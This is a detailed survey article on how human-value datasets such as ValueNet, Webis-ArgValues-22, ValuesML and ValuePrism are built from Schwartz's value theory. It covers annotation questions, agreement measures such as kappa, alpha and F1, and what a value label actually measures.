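# Human-value datasets: how they are built, and what a value label measures

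## Human values and how text is labelled with them

A human-value dataset is a collection of texts, each labelled with a value such as security, benevolence or tradition. The texts may be arguments, news sentences, social media posts or invented situations. Researchers use these datasets to train programs that detect values in writing and to test how well the programs do it. Increasingly, they also use them to audit language models or to steer what the models write. Most of the datasets take their list of values from psychology, where a value is something a person holds. Much of the difficulty in interpreting the labels arises because the datasets attach values to pieces of text instead.

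### What a value is

The American psychologist Milton Rokeach's influential 1973 definition, quoted in the *Values* entry of the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, describes a value as an enduring belief that one way of behaving, or one state of existence, is preferable to its opposite. Rokeach defined a value system as an organisation of such beliefs "along a continuum of relative importance". Shalom Schwartz, the psychologist whose theory supplies the categories for most value datasets, kept both ideas. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) describes basic values as goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and "serve as guiding principles in the life of a person or group". *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) points out that security and independence are values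 on this definition, while thirst and a taste for blue ties are not.

The theory is about how a person ranks values, not whether they mention them. Nearly everyone cares about safety and freedom to some degree, but people differ in which they put first when the two conflict. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, uses churchgoing as an example. Attending church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence, while conflicting somewhat with hedonism, stimulation and self-direction. The trade-off among all these values guides the person.

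Schwartz therefore designed his questionnaires to recover a ranking of each respondent's values. In one of them, respondents read one- or two-sentence descriptions of people ("It is important to him to be rich") and rate how much each person resembles them on a six-point scale. Some respondents give high marks to everything, so researchers correct for each respondent's average, for instance by subtracting it. Suppose Anna rates security at 5 and averages 5 over all the descriptions, while Ben rates security at 4 and averages 3. After the subtraction, Anna's score is 0 and Ben's is +1, so security ranks higher for Ben even though Anna gave it the higher mark.

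A single opinion is weak evidence of a person's values because several values can lie behind it. Schwartz calls it "hazardous" to infer a person's priorities from answers to particular attitude questions. Someone who picks "protecting freedom of speech" as the most important national goal is probably tolerant and intellectually open, but could also be an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears government control. Schwartz's warning is about surveys, where the person has at least answered a question about what matters, and a sentence in a newspaper gives even less evidence.

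### The value circle and its divisions

Schwartz derived ten basic values from three things every society has to deal with: people's biological needs, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival of groups. The value circle arranges them by whether pursuing one tends to help or hinder pursuing another. Seeking personal success gets in the way of helping people who need it, so achievement and benevolence lie far apart. Achievement and power lie side by side because both concern social superiority and esteem. The table lists the values in their order around the circle, starting with self-direction, and the last two rows complete the circle.

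| Basic value | Central goal | Divisions in the 19-value version | Wider group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Undivided | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Undivided | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Undivided | Self-enhancement |
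| Power | Status, control of people and resources | Dominance; resources; face | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability of self and society | Personal; societal | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited custom and religion | Tradition; humility | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts that upset others or break norms | Rules; interpersonal | Conservation |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people close to oneself | Caring; dependability | Self-transcendence |
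| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance | Self-transcendence |

On the circle, openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. Schwartz reports that researchers have found this basic structure in samples from 67 countries. Two of the 19 values lie on borders. Face (protecting one's public image) is between power and security, and humility is between conservation and self-transcendence.

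The circle of values is a continuum, so the number of values it is divided into is a matter of convenience. Schwartz wrote in 1992 that the original division "is arbitrary" and that a better one might replace it. The 19-value version was an attempt at a better one, which Schwartz and colleagues tested on 6,059 people in ten countries. Their analysis distinguished all 19 values and largely confirmed their order around the circle. The finer division can matter a good deal. In data from Italy, Spain and Germany, people who prioritised societal security tended to see immigration as harmful, whereas personal security did not predict that view.

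Values such as "universalism" and "conformity" are rather abstract for someone labelling text. In *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments*, Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2022) therefore built a taxonomy, a fixed list for annotators to choose from, of 54 concrete values such as "have a safe country" and "be polite". They started from Schwartz's refined theory and compared it with three other instruments: Rokeach's survey, the Life Values Inventory (made for counselling) and the World Values Survey. From this comparison they added nine values, including "have privacy", "be courageous" and "be logical". The 54 values fall into 20 categories: Schwartz's 19 and a new one, "universalism: objectivity", for being logical and having an objective view.

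The taxonomy keeps the theory's value names and circular order, but annotators mark only whether a value is present. Kiesel and colleagues mention ranking the marked values by importance as a possible later step. Without that ranking, an argument can be labelled with opposing values without contradiction. Most of the arguments they labelled had both a personal and a social focus, which the theory places on opposite sides of the circle.

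### From a sentence to a label

Dataset makers first choose an annotation unit, the stretch of text that will receive a label. The unit determines how much an annotator can know about motives and consequences. *Values in News and Political Manifestos* (Reitis-Münstermann, Schulze Brock and colleagues, 2024) provides guidelines for a European Commission project that labels individual sentences. *Event-Centric Human Value Understanding in News-Domain Texts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses units of several sizes, from one small event to a whole article.

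Next, the makers put a question to each annotator, who may be a paid crowdworker, a specialist or a language model. The wording varies more than the shared vocabulary of values would suggest:

- Kiesel and colleagues had annotators imagine a person making an argument. If someone asked that person "Why is that good?", might the answer be "Because it is good to", followed by one of the 54 values?
- Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Value Expressions in Social Media Posts*, asked to what extent a post reflects a given value.
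- Wang and colleagues name an actor, meaning a person, group or institution in the text, and look for the values the unit expresses with respect to that actor.

Some datasets also record direction, meaning whether the value is served or violated. The European guidelines call the two directions "attained" and "constrained", and Wang and colleagues call them "aligned" and "contradictory".

Aggregation then combines the annotators' answers into one label. If three annotators answer yes, yes and no for security, a majority vote gives "security", and the final label doesn't record the disagreement. Kiesel and colleagues instead used a statistical program to merge their annotators' answers. For *ValuesML*, the dataset made with the European guidelines, Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues (2026) had expert curators settle disagreements. The resulting label serves as the ground truth,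 or gold label, which is the answer treated as correct when training or scoring a model. Some researchers dispute whether value labels should be treated this way.

In the news sentence "The minister banned the march to keep the streets safe", an annotator following the European guidelines would most likely mark societal security, because personal security is reserved for individuals, families and friends. Power (dominance) could arguably be added, since a ban is control over people, but annotators are instructed to look for the most prominent value, and safety is mentioned explicitly. The direction would be "attained", because a commitment or an announced plan counts as attainment under the guidelines. This would not mean that the streets became safer, and the label would probably stay the same even if the next sentence reported a riot.

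### Five things a label could report

"Societal security" is a sensible label for the minister's sentence, but it could answer at least five different questions.

| What the label reports | Question behind it | Answer for the minister's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The text's appeal | Which value does the wording invoke? | Societal security |
| The writer's priority | How high does the writer rank that value? | Unknown |
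| The actor's motive | Which value does someone in the text act on? | Minister: societal security, going by the stated reason. Marchers: not stated |
| The event's effect | Which values does the event serve or hinder, and for whom? | Serves public safety if the ban works; hinders the marchers' freedom of action |
| The annotator's attitude | Does the annotator approve? | Depends on the annotator |

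Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues set out to record the values a text appeals to. Their guidelines state that annotations mark values in the text, "and not the values of the author". This separation is sensible, because a reporter, the minister's press officer and an organiser of the march could each have written the sentence while ranking security quite differently. In argument datasets, the values in a text can differ even more from those of its writer. Most of the arguments that Kiesel and colleagues labelled came from an earlier collection for which crowdworkers wrote one argument for a proposal and one against it, so an argument is weak evidence of what its writer believed.

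The reason given in the sentence may not be the minister's real motive, because a minister who mainly wanted to silence opponents would give the same reason. The sentence also leaves out why the marchers were marching. It might have been for higher wages, for the climate or against immigration, and each cause would point to a different part of the value circle.

An actor-agnostic label attaches to the text without naming who holds the value, so it cannot distinguish the minister from the marchers. An actor-conditioned label attaches to a pair, the text and one actor, so the sentence gets two sets of labels. Under Wang and colleagues' scheme, which uses the 54-value taxonomy, the minister would plausibly get "have a safe country", marked as aligned, and the marchers "have freedom of action", marked as contradictory.

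Wang and colleagues use a definition that covers an actor's "described behaviors, interactions, constraints, or outcomes", which includes both what actors do and what happens to them. The minister's label describes a purpose, while the marchers' label describes something the ban did to them. Reading "contradictory" as a motive would imply that the marchers were against freedom of action, when nearly the opposite is true. Naming the actor shows who the label is about, but may not show whether it describes a motive or an effect.

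Direction can also depend on the person one has in mind. Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues discuss a sentence about the link between social class and political power in the United States. They conclude that the link helps or hinders the value of power (resources) depending on the person's class. Framing has a similar effect. Scharfbillig and colleagues note that the same policy can appear as a guarantee of freedom in one text and as a threat to safety in another.

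The annotator's attitude is the easiest of the five to overlook. An annotator who thinks the ban was heavy-handed may hesitate to credit the minister with security. Some datasets are about attitudes. Epstein and colleagues describe ValueNet, a collection of more than 20,000 short scenarios, as a dataset of human attitudes. But annotators can also interpret a text differently without differing in attitude. When Epstein and colleagues showed people the post "Not all disabilities are visible!", every annotator found universal concern in it and none found tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some took the post as a reminder to be humble in judging others. An annotator could read it either way without liking or disliking humility.

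### Measuring agreement and accuracy

Two annotators will sometimes agree by luck, especially about a value that rarely occurs, where "no" is nearly always the answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching answers and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each annotator answers yes. Suppose two annotators judge 100 sentences for the value of security. Both answer yes on 20 and no on 60. They disagree on the other 20, with each annotator answering yes on ten. Observed agreement is 0.80. Each annotator answered yes 30% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58, and kappa is 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52.

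Humility is much rarer. Both annotators answer yes on 2 sentences and no on 90, and they disagree on 8, with each annotator alone answering yes on 4. Raw agreement rises to 0.92, but chance alone would give about 0.89, so kappa falls to about 0.29. Although the annotators agree more often, they are less able to identify the same sentences as humble.

Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead:

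$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if all the answers were paired at random. In the security example, $D_o$ is 0.20. The pooled answers are 60 yes and 140 no, and two drawn at random differ with probability 0.422. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.20 / 0.422, or about 0.53, almost the same as kappa. Alpha also handles more than two annotators and missing answers, which are both common in value datasets. On both scales, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Scharfbillig and colleagues cite 0.667 as a common threshold for alpha.

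For scoring a program against the gold labels, the usual measure is F1. It combines precision, the share of the program's labels that are correct, with recall, the share of gold labels that the program finds. In terms of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

There are two ways to average F1 across many values. Suppose a program finds 80 of 100 gold labels for security and adds 20 wrong ones, for an F1 of 0.80. For humility, it finds 1 of 10 and adds 1 wrong one, for an F1 of 0.17. Macro F1 averages the two scores and gives 0.48. Micro F1 pools the counts first (81 true positives, 21 false positives, 29 false negatives) and gives 0.76. Micro F1 mostly reflects how the program does on common values, while macro F1 drops when it fails on rare ones. Wang and colleagues report a micro F1 of 0.47 and a macro F1 of 0.40 for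 Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, on their 54 values.

An average can also hide a wide spread. The best program that Kiesel and colleagues tried had a macro F1 of only 0.25 over the individual values, compared with 0.16 for assigning every value to every argument, but it scored 0.81 on "have good health". In their usual forms, all of these measures also treat every mistake equally. Confusing societal security with its near neighbour conformity (rules) lowers the score as much as confusing it with stimulation, on the other side of the circle.

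High agreement and a high F1 do not establish construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. Even if ten annotators all marked the minister's sentence as societal security and a program copied their labels without error, that would not show whether the minister ranks security above freedom. One way to test validity is to measure the same thing by two methods and check whether the results correlate strongly with each other and less with measures of different things. Schwartz did this with two value questionnaires given to Israeli students. Power scores on one correlated at 0.60 with power scores on the other, at 0.39 with neighbouring achievement, and at −0.43 with universalism, which lies across the circle. For text labels, the right comparison depends on which of the five questions the label is supposed to answer. Labels for the writer's priority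 need to be checked against the writer's own ranking, while evidence about the minister is needed if the label is meant to identify the minister's motive.

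## How the datasets labelled by people were built

ValueNet, Webis-ArgValues-22 and ValuesML all take their categories from Schwartz's theory, but their labellers answered different questions about different kinds of text. In *VALUENET*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) collected 21,374 short descriptions of everyday situations because they wanted chatbots to speak in line with a person's values. Kiesel and colleagues collected 5,270 arguments as Webis-ArgValues-22, which Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues (2024) enlarged to 9,324 in *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments*. For ValuesML, Scharfbillig and colleagues had specialists in values research label news articles and party manifestos in nine languages.

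### Choosing the texts

Qiu and colleagues took ValueNet's scenarios from Social-Chem-101, a corpus about everyday social norms. They searched it with a list of keywords for each of Schwartz's ten values, and a scenario that contained a keyword became a candidate for that keyword's value. Some keywords came from Schwartz's definitions, some were words that people associate with those, and the rest were close to them in GloVe, a model that places words with similar uses near each other. The scenarios average about 12 tokens (roughly, words), and some are as short as "I miss mom".

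A keyword search misses acts that express a value but are described without its keywords. Each ValueNet entry also pairs a scenario with a single value, so an entry about benevolence doesn't show whether the same act serves conformity or hinders self-direction.

A comparison table by Wang and colleagues wrongly gives EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of conversations, as the source of ValueNet's scenarios. Qiu and colleagues instead used those conversations to test whether value scores help a program recognise emotions and reply with empathy. The mistake matters a little, because ValueNet scenarios stand alone, without the speaker, listener and earlier turns that a line of dialogue has.

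Of the 5,270 arguments in Webis-ArgValues-22, 5,020 make up the US part, which comes from an IBM collection. Crowdworkers wrote these arguments for and against 71 set topics, about 70 per topic, so the choice of topics largely determines which values are common. For example, an argument about adopting an austerity regime will probably mention debt, whatever its writer cares about. Kiesel and colleagues kept all the arguments on a topic together when they divided the data for training and testing, so that a program could not score well just by memorizing topics.

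The other 250 arguments come from editorials on a pan-African news platform (50), the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu (100) and an Indian site that prepares readers for group discussions (100). Kiesel and colleagues warn that these samples do not represent the cultures they come from.

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues added about 3,000 more of the IBM arguments and 1,098 from an online consultation on the future of the European Union. Smaller additions included 80 arguments from New York Times editorials about the pandemic and 279 from the Nahj al-Balagha, a collection of Islamic sermons, letters and sayings. The IBM arguments still make up 79% of the enlarged dataset, which no longer includes the 50 African arguments. For the Nahj al-Balagha, the researchers wrote the conclusions themselves and reworded a few statements so that they opposed the conclusion. A label on a reworded statement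 is hardly evidence of what the original speaker valued.

ValuesML is built from real political writing. For each of seven languages, Scharfbillig and colleagues drew 32,500 articles at random from the Europe Media Monitor, a news-monitoring system, and used topic tags to narrow them to about 600. The leader of each language team then picked up to 300 that looked "value-laden". Hebrew and Turkish articles went through a slightly different filter. The team selected articles this way because expert time is scarce and earlier work suggests that only about a third of texts contain an identifiable value. As a result, the dataset can't show how often values occur in European news, and its makers don't claim that it can.

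The finished collection has 2,648 texts (2,354 articles and 294 excerpts from the manifestos of 70 parties), which contain 74,231 sentences. Societal security is the most common value, and hedonism, humility and tradition are the rarest, roughly as one would expect from articles about defence, immigration and the economy.

### The question each annotator answered

ValueNet's crowdworkers judged one value at a time. They first saw three examples with correct answers, and the value's definition stayed on screen throughout. For each scenario they answered yes, no or unrelated. Qiu and colleagues coded these answers as +1, −1 and 0, and called the result "utility".

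Qiu and colleagues explain this number in three ways, which match three of the five readings in the previous section. In one passage, the workers judge how a scenario will affect a value, so the label describes the event's effect. In another, the label records the annotator's attitude, seen through the "lens" of the value. Later, Qiu and colleagues treat the scores of a model trained on these labels as a profile of the speaker's priorities. For example, they take "forcing my daughter to sleep in her own bed" to imply that the speaker values power and conformity.

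Reading the label as the event's effect, or more exactly as whether the act fits the value, matches the task best. Qiu and colleagues explain that an action with high utility would be more desirable to people who appreciate the value in question. A worker who dislikes power could therefore answer yes to the example of the daughter's bed without approving of the act. Reading the label as the speaker's priority is hardest to defend, because parents with many different priorities want to sleep.

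There is also some direct evidence against reading the labels as anyone's priorities. *Value Portrait* (2025) sampled 20 ValueNet items and asked 40 people about each act, using the wording "Will you do or say". The same people filled in one of Schwartz's questionnaires. Only one item's answers lined up with scores on the value ValueNet had assigned to it. ValueNet labelled "I bought her gifts from Amazon Prime" as universalism, but people who ranked universalism high were less likely to answer yes. With only 40 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.31 to differ significantly from zero, so the test would have missed weaker links. Still, one in 20 is a very poor result for using ValueNet to profile speakers.

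For the argument datasets, annotators imagined asking someone who made the argument, "Why is that good?" They then took each of the 54 values in turn and answered yes or no to the question "might this be their justification?" The instructions described one to five values as typical for an argument and advised against marking more than ten.

This question is about which values the text appeals to. Because it uses the word "might", any plausible justification counts, including one the writer never had in mind. That probably helps explain why 94% of the arguments in the enlarged dataset are labelled with at least two values.

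Labels that come from asking why something is good also don't show whether the text describes a value being upheld or violated. One argument from Zhihu supports protecting privacy because criminal gangs use leaked personal information to commit fraud. It describes a loss of privacy, but its labels include "have privacy". An expert following the ValuesML guidelines would more likely record a constrained value, such as security, and a ValueNet worker shown the leak under security would presumably answer no. The same content could therefore be labelled "present", "constrained" or −1, depending on the dataset.

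Kiesel and colleagues required all annotators of the arguments to be located in the United States, to ensure good English. These workers also labelled the African, Chinese and Indian arguments, with short explanations of unfamiliar terms such as China's "996" overtime system. The labels on the Zhihu arguments therefore record which justifications seemed plausible to US-based crowdworkers reading a translation. Kiesel and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may misread values implied in texts from another culture. Nobody in China labelled the same arguments for comparison, so the size of the problem is unknown.

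For ValuesML, experts marked a stretch of text, chose from Schwartz's 19 values, preferring the most prominent one, and recorded one of two directions for it or "undecided". The labelling was meant to be strict. According to Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024*, the page for a competition that used the dataset, a sentence about money appeals to power (resources) only if the money is an essential part of the sentence and an important part of some decision. Words such as "budgets" or "costs" are not enough by themselves.

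These labels also record which values the text appeals to, as the guidelines intended. The attained and constrained labels roughly indicate the event's effect on a value, but only as the text presents it. The guidelines made "attained" the preferred label in ambiguous cases, which partly explains why more values are labelled attained than constrained. Only security is more often constrained, probably because political texts tend to bring it up by describing threats.

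### From several answers to one label

Four workers judged each ValueNet scenario. Their raw agreement was 64.9%, and Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.48. Qiu and colleagues then kept only the scenarios on which at least three of the four gave the same answer, because they wanted commonly shared attitudes. The kappa of 0.48 describes the answers before this step. Agreement is higher in the released data, which leaves out the scenarios that divided the workers most and so can't be used to test a program on them.

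Qiu and colleagues also released an "augmented" version, which adds back low-agreement scenarios with the label "unrelated". Suppose two workers say that an act serves benevolence and two say that it violates benevolence. All four consider benevolence relevant, but the augmented version can label the scenario "unrelated" to it. Qiu and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, on the data. The recoding raised its F1 from 0.50 to 0.55 on "unrelated" but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.41 on "yes" and from 0.73 to 0.67 on "no".

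*EAVIT* (2025), which presents a method for detecting values with language models, uses the augmented version as a test and describes it as manually labelled. That description is accurate for the workers' answers, but less accurate for a label that replaced them.

*Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?* (2023) changes the meaning of the numbers again. It merges +1 and −1 into a single "relevant" class and treats 0 as irrelevant. This is reasonable for the original data, but in the augmented version, scenarios on which workers had split between yes and no would wrongly count as irrelevant. Qiu and colleagues used a model trained on the labels to provide the reward for training a chatbot.

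The argument datasets needed far more answers, because three people judged every argument on all 54 values. Webis-ArgValues-22 required about 850,000 judgements. After a trial round, Kiesel and colleagues chose 27 workers to do most of the labelling. Workers spent an average of 2 minutes and 40 seconds on each argument, or about three seconds per value. Average alpha over the values was 0.49, and the researchers found that most of the disagreement came from the difficulty of judging 54 values at once.

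They merged the answers with MACE, a statistical method that estimates both the true labels and each annotator's reliability from the answers alone. MACE assumes that an annotator sometimes reports the true label and otherwise guesses according to a personal habit. It gives more weight to annotators whose answers tend to match those of others.

One trusted worker can therefore outvote two others. Suppose Anna reports the true label 90% of the time, while Ben and Carla each do so 30% of the time, and all three otherwise guess yes or no with equal probability. Anna's answer is then correct 95% of the time, and Ben's and Carla's 65%. If Anna says yes, Ben and Carla say no, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of yes are:

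$$\frac{0.95}{0.05}\times\left(\frac{0.35}{0.65}\right)^2 \approx 5.5$$

This corresponds to a probability of about 85%, so the label is yes, whereas a majority vote would have given no. MACE works well if Ben and Carla are careless, but if they are careful readers who interpret arguments differently from most of the group, it will treat their reading as noise. *Whose Values?* (2025) criticises earlier work on value detection for making the same assumption, that every text has one unambiguous correct label. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) uses the individual answers to predict where readers will differ.

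Kiesel and colleagues checked the 48 arguments to which MACE had given more than ten values and cut each to its five to seven most prevalent values. They also gave each argument the label of every category that contained one of its values. The most common value under "security: personal" is "have a comfortable life", one of the nine values they added to Schwartz's list. It appears in about 18% of the arguments in the enlarged dataset. A program that detects "personal security" in this dataset is therefore often detecting comfort rather than safety.

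Thirteen of the original 27 workers returned to label the 4,780 new arguments for Touché23-ValueEval, and alpha fell to 0.41. The new texts may have been harder to label, since they included religious aphorisms and newspaper editorials. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues therefore had a values expert from their own team review 727 arguments on which the workers had disagreed, so the final labels for those arguments depend heavily on one person.

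Early programs performed poorly on these labels. The best one on Webis-ArgValues-22 was a BERT model with a mean F1 of 0.25. It found only 19% of the gold labels, and about 40% of the labels it assigned were correct. On the enlarged dataset, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues trained Llama 2, a 2023 language model, on the labels and reached 0.38, while assigning every label to every argument scored 0.13. On the 20 broader categories, the same model scored 0.53 on the main test arguments but only 0.28 on the New York Times ones, evidently because much of what it had learned depended on where the arguments came from.

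Researchers have nevertheless used the labels outside the study of arguments. *Steering Geometry* (2026), which uses Schwartz's values to steer language models, takes 25,517 of its 26,428 sets of contrasting examples from Touché data.

ValuesML used human curators instead of a statistical method to merge the annotators' labels. Before they started, its 66 annotators worked through graded flashcards and all labelled the same speech by the president of the European Commission. Of the texts, 82% had two expert annotators and 12% had one. If two annotators marked the same words with the same value and direction, the label was kept. Otherwise a curator consulted the guidelines and a record of earlier decisions, then chose between the annotators' labels, changed which words a label covered, or discarded it.

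Before curation, alpha was 0.546 on the ten basic values and 0.486 on the 19 narrower ones. Agreement on the ten values varied widely by language, with an alpha of 0.367 for German, 0.409 for English, 0.685 for French and 0.696 for Greek. Only the French and Greek teams passed the usual threshold of 0.667. All the teams had the same guidelines and training, so the differences might reflect the texts, the languages or how closely the members of a team worked together. We can't tell which from the agreement figures alone.

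In one published example, two experts disagreed about a text on an American proposal to drop a test of engine knowledge for bus drivers. One marked the words about getting more qualified drivers "to get kids to school" and chose universalism (concern). The other marked a longer passage, which included a clause about requirements "critical to safety", and chose societal security. Both choices are sensible, but the curator had to pick a label. Scharfbillig and colleagues accept that this can favour consistency over real differences in interpretation, and they describe the results as approximations guided by theory.

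The main agreement figures for the original datasets measure different things, although they are nearly equal at 0.48 for ValueNet, 0.49 for Webis-ArgValues-22 and 0.486 for ValuesML. ValueNet's workers chose one of three answers about a value that the researchers had already picked. The Webis-ArgValues-22 figure is an average over 54 separate yes/no questions. For ValuesML, Scharfbillig and colleagues compared only marked passages that overlapped by at least half their words, so their alpha measures how far experts agree on *which* value a passage expresses and leaves out cases where one expert saw a value and the other saw none.

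### Checking ValuesML against the value circle

If the annotations follow Schwartz's theory, neighbouring values on the circle should appear together more often than opposing ones. Scharfbillig and colleagues tested this with a ratio for each pair of values A and B:

$$R(A,B) = \frac{P(B \mid A)}{P(B)}$$

The ratio is the share of sentences with value A that also have value B, divided by the share of all sentences that have B. A ratio of 1 means that B is as common in sentences with A as in all sentences.

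Several results fit the theory. Stimulation and hedonism, neighbours on the circle, have a ratio of 1.42, while conformity and stimulation, from conflicting sides, have a ratio of 0.27. Unexpectedly, the highest ratio is 2.41, for tradition and hedonism, which Scharfbillig and colleagues attribute to passages about festivals and national celebrations. They conclude that the pattern broadly matches the circle.

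The full set of ratios supports a weaker conclusion, that there is some sign of the circle in the data, but not much. Tradition and conformity are next to each other on the circle, but their ratio is only 0.33, lower than the 0.64 for self-direction and conformity, which are on conflicting sides. The average ratio is 0.64 for the ten pairs of neighbours and 0.48 for the five pairs directly opposite each other. Without stimulation and hedonism, the average for neighbours drops to 0.55.

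The annotation rules may explain the poor match with the circle. Annotators had to look for one dominant value, so two values rarely share a sentence, and nearly all the ratios are below 1. This should lower the ratios most for values that are neighbours on the circle. An expert labelling a sentence about obeying a village's customs, for example, would have to choose between tradition and conformity, whereas a questionnaire respondent can rate both highly. The poor match therefore doesn't show that the experts labelled badly, but this test can't provide much support for their labels either.

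Scharfbillig and colleagues got more encouraging results when they used a program trained on ValuesML to label party manifestos from seven countries. Ecological parties stood out for universalism (nature), conservative parties for tradition and liberal parties for self-direction. Manifestos advertise what a party stands for, so this is good evidence that the labels capture which values a text appeals to, at least in aggregate. Nationalist and radical right-wing parties scored highest on both power and benevolence (caring), which lie on opposing sides of the circle. This is possible because the labels don't rank the values against each other.

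Scharfbillig and colleagues also compared the annotators' own value priorities with the labels they gave and found only weak and unsystematic links. This counts against the worry that ValuesML mostly records its annotators' attitudes. The annotators were trained experts, so the finding may not extend to crowdworkers.

None of the datasets records whose value a label describes. Wang and colleagues later tried to fill this gap with labels for named actors in the news.

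| | ValueNet | Webis-ArgValues-22 | Touché23-ValueEval | ValuesML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Social-Chem-101 | Mostly arguments written to order on 71 topics | Mostly the same, plus a European consultation, religious texts and editorials | News and party manifestos in nine languages |
| Unit | Scenario of about 12 tokens, paired with one value | Argument: conclusion, premise and stance | Argument: conclusion, premise and stance | Sentence, based on marked stretches of text |
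| Annotators | Four crowdworkers per scenario | Three US-based crowdworkers per argument | Three crowdworkers per argument | Usually two experts per text |
| Question | Does the act fit this value? | Might this value be the arguer's justification? | Might this value be the arguer's justification? | Which value does the text express most directly? |
| Direction | +1, −1 or 0 | None | None | Attained, constrained or undecided |
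| Actor | None | None | None | None |
| Aggregation | Keeps items with at least three matching answers | MACE | MACE, with expert review of 727 arguments | Expert curators settle disagreements |
| Closest reading | The event's effect | The text's appeal | The text's appeal | The text's appeal |

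## How scenarios and labels written by language models are made

Crowdworkers made about 850,000 judgements to label Webis-ArgValues-22. Language models can do similar work for far less money, and since 2023 researchers have used them to label texts, write them, or do both.

### Who writes and who labels

To make ValuePrism, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (*Value Kaleidoscope*, 2023) collected situations that people had typed into a website, then used OpenAI's GPT-4 to list the values at stake in each. Wang and colleagues also labeled their news events with a model's help.

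The reverse arrangement, in which people label machine-written text, is less common. The nearest example is CoVal, which Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released at OpenAI. It records which model-written answers to contested prompts people prefer, and includes rubrics describing the values behind those preferences.

In the other datasets discussed here, models produced both the text and the labels. *Value FULCRA* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023) scores the values in models' answers to hostile questions. *ValuePilot* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4 to invent household scenarios and score the possible actions. *Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) presents illustrated dilemmas for household robots. *VIAS* (Mittal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) generates workplace dilemmas as part of a study on making models follow an organisation's values.

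| Dataset | Source of the text | Source of the labels | Value categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValuePrism | Visitors to a public demo | GPT-4 | Open-ended values, rights and duties |
| CoVal | Language models | People | Rubrics for each prompt |
| Value FULCRA | Language models, answering questions from human testers | GPT-4, with people revising uncertain cases | Schwartz's ten values |
| ValuePilot | GPT-4 | GPT-4, with human review | Six chosen values, such as curiosity and fairness |
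| RobotValues | Five language models | Language models | Open-ended, then matched to Schwartz's values and to robot norms |
| VIAS scenarios | Qwen2.5-32B | The value named in the prompt | 21 organisational values |

### Labelling text that already exists

The situations in ValuePrism come from 1.3 million that visitors submitted to the demo of Delphi, a program that gives moral verdicts. Sorensen and colleagues used a smaller model to discard entries that were not actions or had nothing to do with morality, and limited the share of toxic and sexual material. About 31,000 situations remained.

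Sorensen and colleagues call these "real-life situations", but many of the people who wrote them were evidently testing a machine. The largest cluster, with 732 entries, is about stealing bread to relieve hunger. One entry is about turning trusted knights into eternal servants to save a kingdom.

For each situation, GPT-4 had to list any values, rights and duties that people might consider relevant, explain each in a few sentences, and say whether it supported the action, opposed it or could do either. For "telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings", honesty opposes the lie and the friend's well-being supports it. GPT-4 had no fixed list of values to choose from, so the roughly 98,000 value labels use about 4,200 different names. Including rights and duties, there are 218,000 labels.

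A ValuePrism label records a consideration that somebody might raise about an act. If the act is a lie, the label doesn't show whether the person telling it cares about honesty, or which consideration would outweigh the others. The closest of the five readings in the first section is the event's effect on a value, as it was for ValueNet.

Three crowdworkers checked the output for about 3,000 situations, a tenth of the data. All three rated the label as good in 91% of cases, and all three accepted its direction in 87%. Fleiss' kappa was only 0.04 for quality and 0.12 for direction. Low kappas are to be expected when nearly all the answers are the same, but the figures contain a further clue. Individual workers approved 97% of the labels, and if each worker had rejected the other 3% at random, the share that all three approved would be:

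$$0.97^3 \approx 0.91$$

Sorensen and colleagues observed this share, so one worker's rejection of a label was almost no help in predicting whether the others would reject it. The check is decent evidence that few labels looked absurd, but it can't identify the bad ones.

Sorensen and colleagues then trained a model called Kaleido to score how relevant a value is to a situation. They used GPT-4's labels for a situation as positive examples and labels from other situations as negative ones. They acknowledge that this teaches Kaleido something closer to what GPT-4 would mention than to what people would find relevant. To test the difference, they gathered 18 human judgements on each of about 700 considerations. Kaleido's scores correlated at only 0.25 to 0.31 with the share of people who called a consideration relevant. The correlation is probably weak partly because people found nearly all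 of the considerations relevant, so the shares varied little.

*Value FULCRA* labels the behaviour of language models. Yao and colleagues took 2,500 questions from a red team (testers who try to provoke harmful answers) and two model answers to each question. Each of the 5,000 answers is paired with a set of value scores. The published version (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2024) has 20,000 pairs, but the steps below are from the 2023 version.

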